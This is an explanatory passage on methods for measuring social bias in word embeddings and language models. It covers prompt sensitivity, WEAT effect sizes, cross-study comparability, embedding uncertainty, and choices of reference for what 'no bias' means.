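Recall hardly changes because it is calculated only from people who have a given job. Precision also depends on how common the job is in each group. Suppose a system recognizes 80% of nurses and mistakes 1% of everyone else for nurses, whether they are men or women. If 10% of the women in the data are nurses but only 1% of the men, the label "nurse" will be right for about 90% of the women who receive it and only about 45% of the men. Balancing the data removes that gap, although the system treats the two groups exactly as before.

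Sufficiency measures whether a prediction is equally informative about men and women. By this measure, bias appears lower than in the original data when biographies are repeated and almost five times as high when they are dropped. The model is the same in all three columns. Neither the data nor the scoring rule can be called more important here, because the effect of each depends on the other.

### Asking the model

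When auditors question a language model instead of reading its vectors, they must also choose how to word the prompt. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models from 2023 and 2024 associate with physical attributes, such as a moustache or long hair. Some prompts asked for the first "word" that comes to mind and others for the first "gendered pronoun". Some also contained an explicit instruction, as test questions usually do.

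For most models, these changes shifted about half of the total probability from one pronoun to another. For example, a model might go from 70% "he" and 10% "they" to 20% "he" and 60% "they". The prompts that looked most like a test of gender bias generally produced more "they" and less "he". These changes may not be only changes of method, since asking for a gendered pronoun is arguably a different question.

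Gao and Kreiss also varied the scoring, using either the probability of each pronoun or the pronoun the model chose. The choices were more sensitive to the prompt. A small change in a pronoun's probability, such as from 51% to 49%, can change which pronoun is more likely.

Rewording a question has a smaller effect when its meaning stays the same. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. Across five equivalent wordings, 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. Some of this was random, because models don't always give the same answer twice. With three wordings, 10.5% of answers changed, compared with 6.3% when the researchers asked an identical question three times.

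Changes in wording shifted a model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points but mostly left the ranking of the models intact. The type of task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues turned the same stereotypes into four kinds of test, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that widely used tests also rank models differently.

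Measured bias also depends on which part of a response researchers score. Gan and colleagues had models give both an answer and an explanation, and in 34.2% of cases only one of the two indicated bias. In nearly all of those cases, the answer matched the stereotype but the explanation didn't endorse it. When a model has to pick an option, a stereotyped choice may therefore not mean that its explanation would endorse the stereotype.

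Asking for a comparison can matter even more. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that models seemed almost unbiased when asked about one group at a time, but showed severe stereotypes when they had to compare groups. Lin and Li cite psychological research suggesting that comparative questions also reveal implicit bias better in people. The two kinds of question may therefore measure different things, just as replacing the dimension words can change what is measured.

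Fewer studies vary only the group terms, as Tonneau and colleagues did with names, dialect and explicit descriptions. A modern version of Joseph and Morgan's regression would have to vary the group terms, the prompt and the scoring rule together, and no published study appears to do this.

Such a study would also have to deal with refusals, which word vectors never produce. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models rated places on qualities such as how intelligent the residents are. When the prompt gave a place's coordinates, reversing the rating scale so that 0 meant the highest level raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate on intelligence from 10% to 61%. The places a model does rate may not be typical of the rest.

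## Why are scores from different studies hard to compare, and what would help?

Two studies can use the same formula and still report bias on different scales, because a score also depends on the words and vectors that go into it. An effect size of 1.9 in one study and 1.0 in another doesn't show which embedding model is more biased. Comparisons are safer when both models are tested with the same words, formula and preprocessing. Better sampling and reporting would make more comparisons possible, though each has drawbacks.

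### One formula, different scales

Suppose two studies each run a WEAT with two target words per set. The scores are WEAT-style associations, and all the numbers are invented:

| | Set X | Set Y | Gap between means | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Study 2 | 0.16, 0.02 | 0.08, −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The two sets average 0.09 and 0.01 in both studies, so the gap between them is the same. But the effect size is that gap divided by the standard deviation of all four scores, which is 0.041 in Study 1 and 0.081 in Study 2. Study 1 therefore seems to have found about twice as much bias.

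When the two sets are the same size, the effect size can be rewritten as

d = gap / √(average variance within the sets + gap² / 4)

The two studies differ only in the variance within the sets, which is 0.0001 in Study 1 and 0.0049 in Study 2. The higher effect size in Study 1 reflects a real difference, since its sets don't overlap, whereas in Study 2 one word in Y scores higher than one word in X. But effect size measures how cleanly the sets separate, not how far apart they are. Doubling the gap in Study 1 would raise its effect size only from 1.94 to 1.98, because the maximum is 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* concludes that the WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but is unsuitable for measuring how large it is.

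The choice of software can also change the score. The figures above use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Some programs divide by one less than that, which would give 1.68 and 0.86 for the same data, a difference of only about 3% with sixteen target words.

Reporting the raw gap avoids these problems, but the maximum WEAT-style association varies between models. *The SAME score* (2022), which proposes a replacement for the WEAT, gives this as a reason not to compare such scores. Projections, by contrast, always lie between −1 and 1.

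Scores from two models can have the same limits but different scales. If vectors of n numbers pointed in random directions, their projections on any dimension would have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for vectors with 50 numbers and 0.06 for vectors with 300. A projection of 0.12 would be unremarkable in the first model but unusually large in the second. Real vectors aren't random, so the measured spread of ordinary words in each model is a better unit, and Zhang and colleagues used it.

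### Comparisons that break down

Suppose model A has a gender gap of 0.10 for occupations and 0.04 for personality traits, while model B has gaps of 0.12 and 0.05. One study tests model A on occupations and reports 0.10. Another tests model B on traits and reports 0.05. A reader who compares the two papers will think model B is half as biased, although it has the larger gap on both lists. Agreement with survey ratings also depends on the list, because more widely spread ratings tend to produce a higher correlation.

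Even when studies use the same word list, their scores may not be comparable across periods or languages, because the words may not stay the same. "Computer" was once a job title. "Nurse" has one form in English but two in Spanish, "enfermera" and "enfermero", so anyone translating the list has to make a decision about gender. Antoniak and Mimno warn that a word's frequency and meaning can differ between texts, and that researchers often take names from US records even when the text has authors from elsewhere.

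An embedding model may lack some of a test's words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak could run one of Caliskan and colleagues' tests on only one of their three embedding models, because the other two lacked most of the words. A study that drops missing words without reporting it may appear to use the same word list as an earlier study when it doesn't.

Rare words cause a further problem because their vectors are based on less data. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) trained GloVe on American texts from 1900 to 1999 and estimated the uncertainty in each word's vector. Vectors for common words such as "she" and "large" were much more certain than those for rarer words such as "rigs" and "illumination". If an occupation's name was rare in 1900 and common in 1990, an apparent change in its gender score could come largely from the poor early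 estimate.

It is reasonable to compare scores for the same words before and after debiasing, but people often draw conclusions that go beyond the words tested. Most tests cover only occupations and gender, but Joseph and Morgan's list of identities gave a different result for the debiased Google News model.

We also can't infer a model's bias on other dimensions from a low gender score. In an earlier study, Sweeney and Najafian found Numberbatch to be the least gender-biased of the embedding models they compared. But in Joseph and Morgan's comparison, it was the only model with consistently high age correlations, and they warn that it could lead to age discrimination in systems that use it. An engineer who chose Numberbatch for its low gender bias might not think to check for age bias.

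However, the age result may partly reflect what the words mean rather than age stereotypes in Numberbatch. Joseph and Morgan's list includes "toddler", "child", "teenager" and "adult", whose ages follow from their definitions. A model that encodes these definitions will agree with the survey to some extent even if it contains no stereotypes about, say, bankers. The two studies also measured different things, so subtracting the gender result from the age result wouldn't show which bias is worse.

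The measure used to judge a debiasing method can also be misleading. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, tested eight combinations of a debiasing method, an embedding model and a type of group. Bias fell in all eight according to the measure that the method's designers had used, but in only one according to Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

This is partly because several of the methods came from Manzini and colleagues, whose measure in effect adds a word's similarities to different groups instead of subtracting them. Suppose "scientist" has a cosine of 0.30 with "man" and 0.10 with "woman" before a repair, and 0.20 and −0.05 after it. The sum falls from 0.40 to 0.15, which looks like a large improvement, but the difference between the two cosines rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

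### Comparisons that hold up

A comparison is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes:

| What changes | What must stay the same | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| The identity | model, dimension words, formula | which identity leans further towards one end |
| The algorithm | text, all words, formula, preprocessing | an effect of the algorithm |
| The text | algorithm, all words, formula, preprocessing | a difference between the texts, if the words are common and keep their meaning |
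| The model, dimension words or formula | identities and their ratings | which option agrees better with this survey |
| The vectors, through debiasing | all words, formula, preprocessing | the effect on these identities along this dimension |

Preprocessing includes steps such as converting text to lowercase, scaling vectors to length 1 and whitening. "The same words" has to mean words that both models contain. Researchers also need to train each model more than once if they can, so that they don't mistake the effect of random starting values for a difference between algorithms or texts.

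Survey agreement is the least affected of these comparisons by differences in scale, because a correlation has no units. If two models are tested on the same 56 identities and ratings, the spread of the ratings can't explain why one has a higher correlation. A researcher can check whether the difference could be chance by drawing 56 identities at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculating both correlations on that sample. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the same model has the higher correlation. This works better than comparing separate confidence intervals, because an unusual identity may affect both models in the same way.

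Such a result still applies only to the identities tested. A researcher who wants to say that one model captures gender better in general needs a list that represents a wider population.

### Choosing identities and reporting their ratings

Joseph and Morgan estimate that there are tens of thousands of identities. The themed groups they used guaranteed some variety, but the results don't show how embeddings perform on identities as a whole. To find that out, a researcher would first have to define the population, such as every word for a kind of person that appears in at least 2,500 tweets in a given collection. The researcher could then divide the population into groups, such as occupations and family roles, draw words at random from each, and weight the results by group size to get an estimate for the whole population.

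The survey would take the most resources. With 56 randomly chosen identities, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.27 to 0.67. With 200, it narrows to between 0.39 and 0.60. If each respondent rates four identities and each identity needs fifteen ratings, as in Joseph and Morgan's survey, 200 identities would require about 750 respondents.

Random sampling also brings in obscure words, which respondents may not know and whose vectors are unreliable. Setting a minimum frequency helps, but the conclusions then apply only to common identities. There is also no neutral way to define the population, because counting every identity equally measures something different from weighting each one by how often people use it.

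Once a survey exists, reporting the spread of its ratings takes almost no extra work. For each list and dimension, a paper could give the standard deviation of the average ratings and an estimate of their reliability, so readers can see whether a low correlation might come from a narrow range. Publishing every respondent's answers would be even better. Joseph and Morgan couldn't study disagreement among respondents in Bolukbasi and colleagues' data because only the average for each occupation was available.

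It would also help to report a regression slope, which shows how far an identity's embedding position moves, on average, for each extra point in its rating. If the relation is a straight line, choosing identities with a narrower range of ratings lowers the correlation but doesn't change the slope. Because the slope is in the embedding's units, it is useful for comparing lists within one model but not for comparing models.

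### Showing how much the choices matter

A researcher can test whether a conclusion depends on particular choices by repeating the analysis with different ones. Suppose a study asks which of two newspapers has the stronger gender stereotypes, using four lists of dimension words, three formulas and three trained copies of each model. That gives 36 comparisons. If 34 of them find stronger stereotypes in the same newspaper, the conclusion is fairly secure. If only 20 do, the researcher should report that, even if their preferred combination gives a clear result.

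The calculations take little compute, but deciding what to include takes judgement. Adding a list of stereotyped occupations to represent women would widen the range without showing how scores vary across reasonable lists. The WEAT-style association and the projection on the mean difference would always rank words the same way, so counting both could make a result look more robust than it is. It is best to choose the options before seeing the results. Even then, the range isn't a confidence interval, because its width depends on which options the researcher thought of.

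The words on a list are themselves a source of uncertainty, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's Bayesian model can estimate. The model requires more statistical expertise than a WEAT, and a short list often gives a range of estimates too wide to support any conclusion. Although inconvenient for the researcher, a wide range is useful to readers because it shows how uncertain the result is.

Vallebueno and colleagues' method, GloVe-V, estimates a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too little text about a word. GloVe adjusts words' own vectors and their neighbour vectors so that the dot products between them, plus some constants, match the logarithms of how often the words appear together. GloVe-V keeps the neighbour vectors and constants fixed after training. Finding the vector for "nurse" then becomes an ordinary weighted regression, in which each neighbour of "nurse" is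 a data point. The uncertainty in the vector follows from the standard formula:

Σ = σ² × (sum of f × v vᵀ over the word's neighbours)⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each number in the vector is and how the errors are related. σ² is the error left over after fitting, v is a neighbour's vector, and f is the weight GloVe gives that pair of words. Each additional neighbour adds to the sum, which the formula inverts, so the uncertainty shrinks.

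To find out how this affects a bias score, a researcher draws many possible vectors for each word from the estimated distribution and calculates the score each time. Drawing vectors is much faster than the usual alternative, which is to retrain the model on many random selections of documents. If "nurse" leans female in 99% of the draws, the text contains enough data to settle its direction. Vallebueno and colleagues have also published vectors and uncertainties for their historical American texts.

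Retraining on different documents shows whether a few texts are responsible for a result. GloVe-V can't show this because it treats the texts as fixed. Its formula also requires a word to have more distinct neighbours than there are numbers in its vector, so researchers may have to exclude rare words or use shorter vectors. GloVe-V doesn't work for word2vec as it stands, and it can't show whether a different list of words would have changed the result.

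Readers can't do any of these checks unless they know which words a study used. When Antoniak and Mimno collected their 178 lists, they couldn't locate one paper's full list. Several other papers didn't make clear which list went with which experiment, and more than one project had sources that contradicted each other.

Antoniak and Mimno recommend publishing every word list, not just leaving it in the code, under a unique label that matches it to an experiment. A paper should also define the concept each list represents, say where the words came from and explain why they are suitable. Researchers should check the words' frequency, part of speech, similarity and pairing, and compare the list with alternatives. This takes little time compared with running a survey. But documentation only makes a poor list easier to spot, and researchers can still reuse a well-documented list simply because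 it is convenient.

### Saying what no bias would look like

Most formulas assume that an unbiased word is equally close to both ends of a dimension. Bommasani and Liang argue that researchers should state this assumption, because bias is always a departure from some reference. Their framework measures how strongly a word is associated with each group, converts these associations into shares that sum to 1, and adds up the absolute differences between those shares and the reference shares.

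For example, suppose "scientist" has a cosine of 0.30 with words for men and 0.20 with words for women. The shares are 60% and 40%. Whether this counts as bias depends on the reference (the employment and text figures are invented):

| Reference | Men | Women | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Share of scientists in employment | 70% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Associations in the training text | 60% | 40% | 0 |

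The first two results are equal in size, but "scientist" leans too far towards men by the first standard and not far enough by the second. A paper should therefore report the direction as well as the size.

The framework also works for more than two groups and for text as well as vectors, so Bommasani and Liang could test whether a language model adds to the bias in its training data. Compared with GPT-2's training text, gender bias was stronger in the model's internal vectors but slightly weaker in the text it generated.

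However, converting cosines to shares can make a weak association with both groups look like a strong bias. Cosines of 0.03 and 0.01 give shares of 75% and 25%, and a bias of 0.5 against an equal reference. Cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 give a bias of only 0.2, although the gap between them is five times as large. The method also works only if the associations aren't negative, and cosines sometimes are. Finally, a 60% share of cosine similarity isn't the same kind of quantity as a 60% share of jobs, so a bias score of zero against employment figures has no clear meaning.

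Bommasani and Liang used the same word lists to test how well several formulas tracked women's and men's employment in 104 professions, across the twentieth century and in recent data. Their own scores correlated significantly with the employment figures in every case, while scores from formulas based on principal components often did not. Bommasani and Liang suggest that averaging is more reliable. The choice of formula mattered more here than in Joseph and Morgan's study, but the benchmark was employment, not beliefs. Unsuitable word pairs could also explain part of the difference.

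Another way to define "no bias" is to measure words that shouldn't show any. Manzini and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal average cosine distance between words for groups and stereotypes, so they took the average of 0.859 for religion in the Reddit model, about 0.14 below the ideal, as evidence of bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that only 56% of the distances for neutral words were within 0.14 of the ideal, so by this standard nearly half the associations with neutral words would also seem to need correcting.

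Control words can also reveal side effects of debiasing. After debiasing for race, the share of ordinary, non-stereotyped words about people that fell within the corresponding limits dropped from 67% to 55%, so the procedure had moved words that nobody had considered biased. The drawback of using control words is that researchers must choose and defend another list, and people may disagree about which words are neutral.

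Researchers cannot settle which reference is right by calculation. With employment figures as the reference, a model that repeats existing inequalities would look unbiased, while with equal shares, an accurate description of the workforce would count as bias. When two studies use different references, readers can at least see why the results disagree.

### Fitting a dimension to human ratings

A more ambitious solution is to express embedding scores in the same units as survey ratings. Erk and Apidianaki do this by looking for a direction along which each word's position, multiplied by one constant and added to another, is as close as possible to its human rating. If two models could both predict ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, their scores would be directly comparable.

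Ratings alone weren't enough, because the vectors contain 300 numbers and most of the categories had only about 50 rated items, so some direction always fitted the training ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki could even fit ratings that they had randomly assigned to the wrong words. They therefore kept the direction close to the one that the dimension words define, and added those words to the training data with extreme ratings.

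They tested the method on Grand and colleagues' ratings, keeping a fifth of the words out of training each time. The table shows the share of pairs in the correct order, averaged over combinations of category and property:

| Vectors | Dimension words only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

With GloVe, combining the two raised accuracy by 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases where dimension words had worked worst, but by only 1.7 points where they had worked best. The share rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for professions and gender, and from 0.47 to 0.82 for how exciting people find different cities. For how formal and how complex words are, the fitted dimensions mostly did no better than dimension words alone.

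These gains are probably smaller than they look, because most of the pairs compare a new word with one from the training data. A fitted direction can match the training words' ratings almost exactly. If it then put every new word in the middle of the scale, it would still get about 75% of those pairs right, despite using no information about the new words. Dimension words don't have this advantage, because they don't use the ratings.

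Erk and Apidianaki scaled the ratings to have a variance of 1, so guessing the average for every word would give a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method had a typical error of 0.7 with GloVe, modestly better than guessing, but about 2 with BERT and RoBERTa, which is worse than guessing. Fitted dimensions are therefore not yet precise enough to put different models on a common scale.

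The method also needs new ratings for every dimension, and Erk and Apidianaki tested it only in English. In studies of stereotypes, the raters' own prejudices also affect the measurements. Erk and Apidianaki say such ratings are less trustworthy for social questions than for the object properties they studied. Researchers who fit a gender dimension to survey ratings also need to test it on identities they didn't use for fitting. Otherwise, it will agree closely with the survey simply because it was fitted to those ratings.
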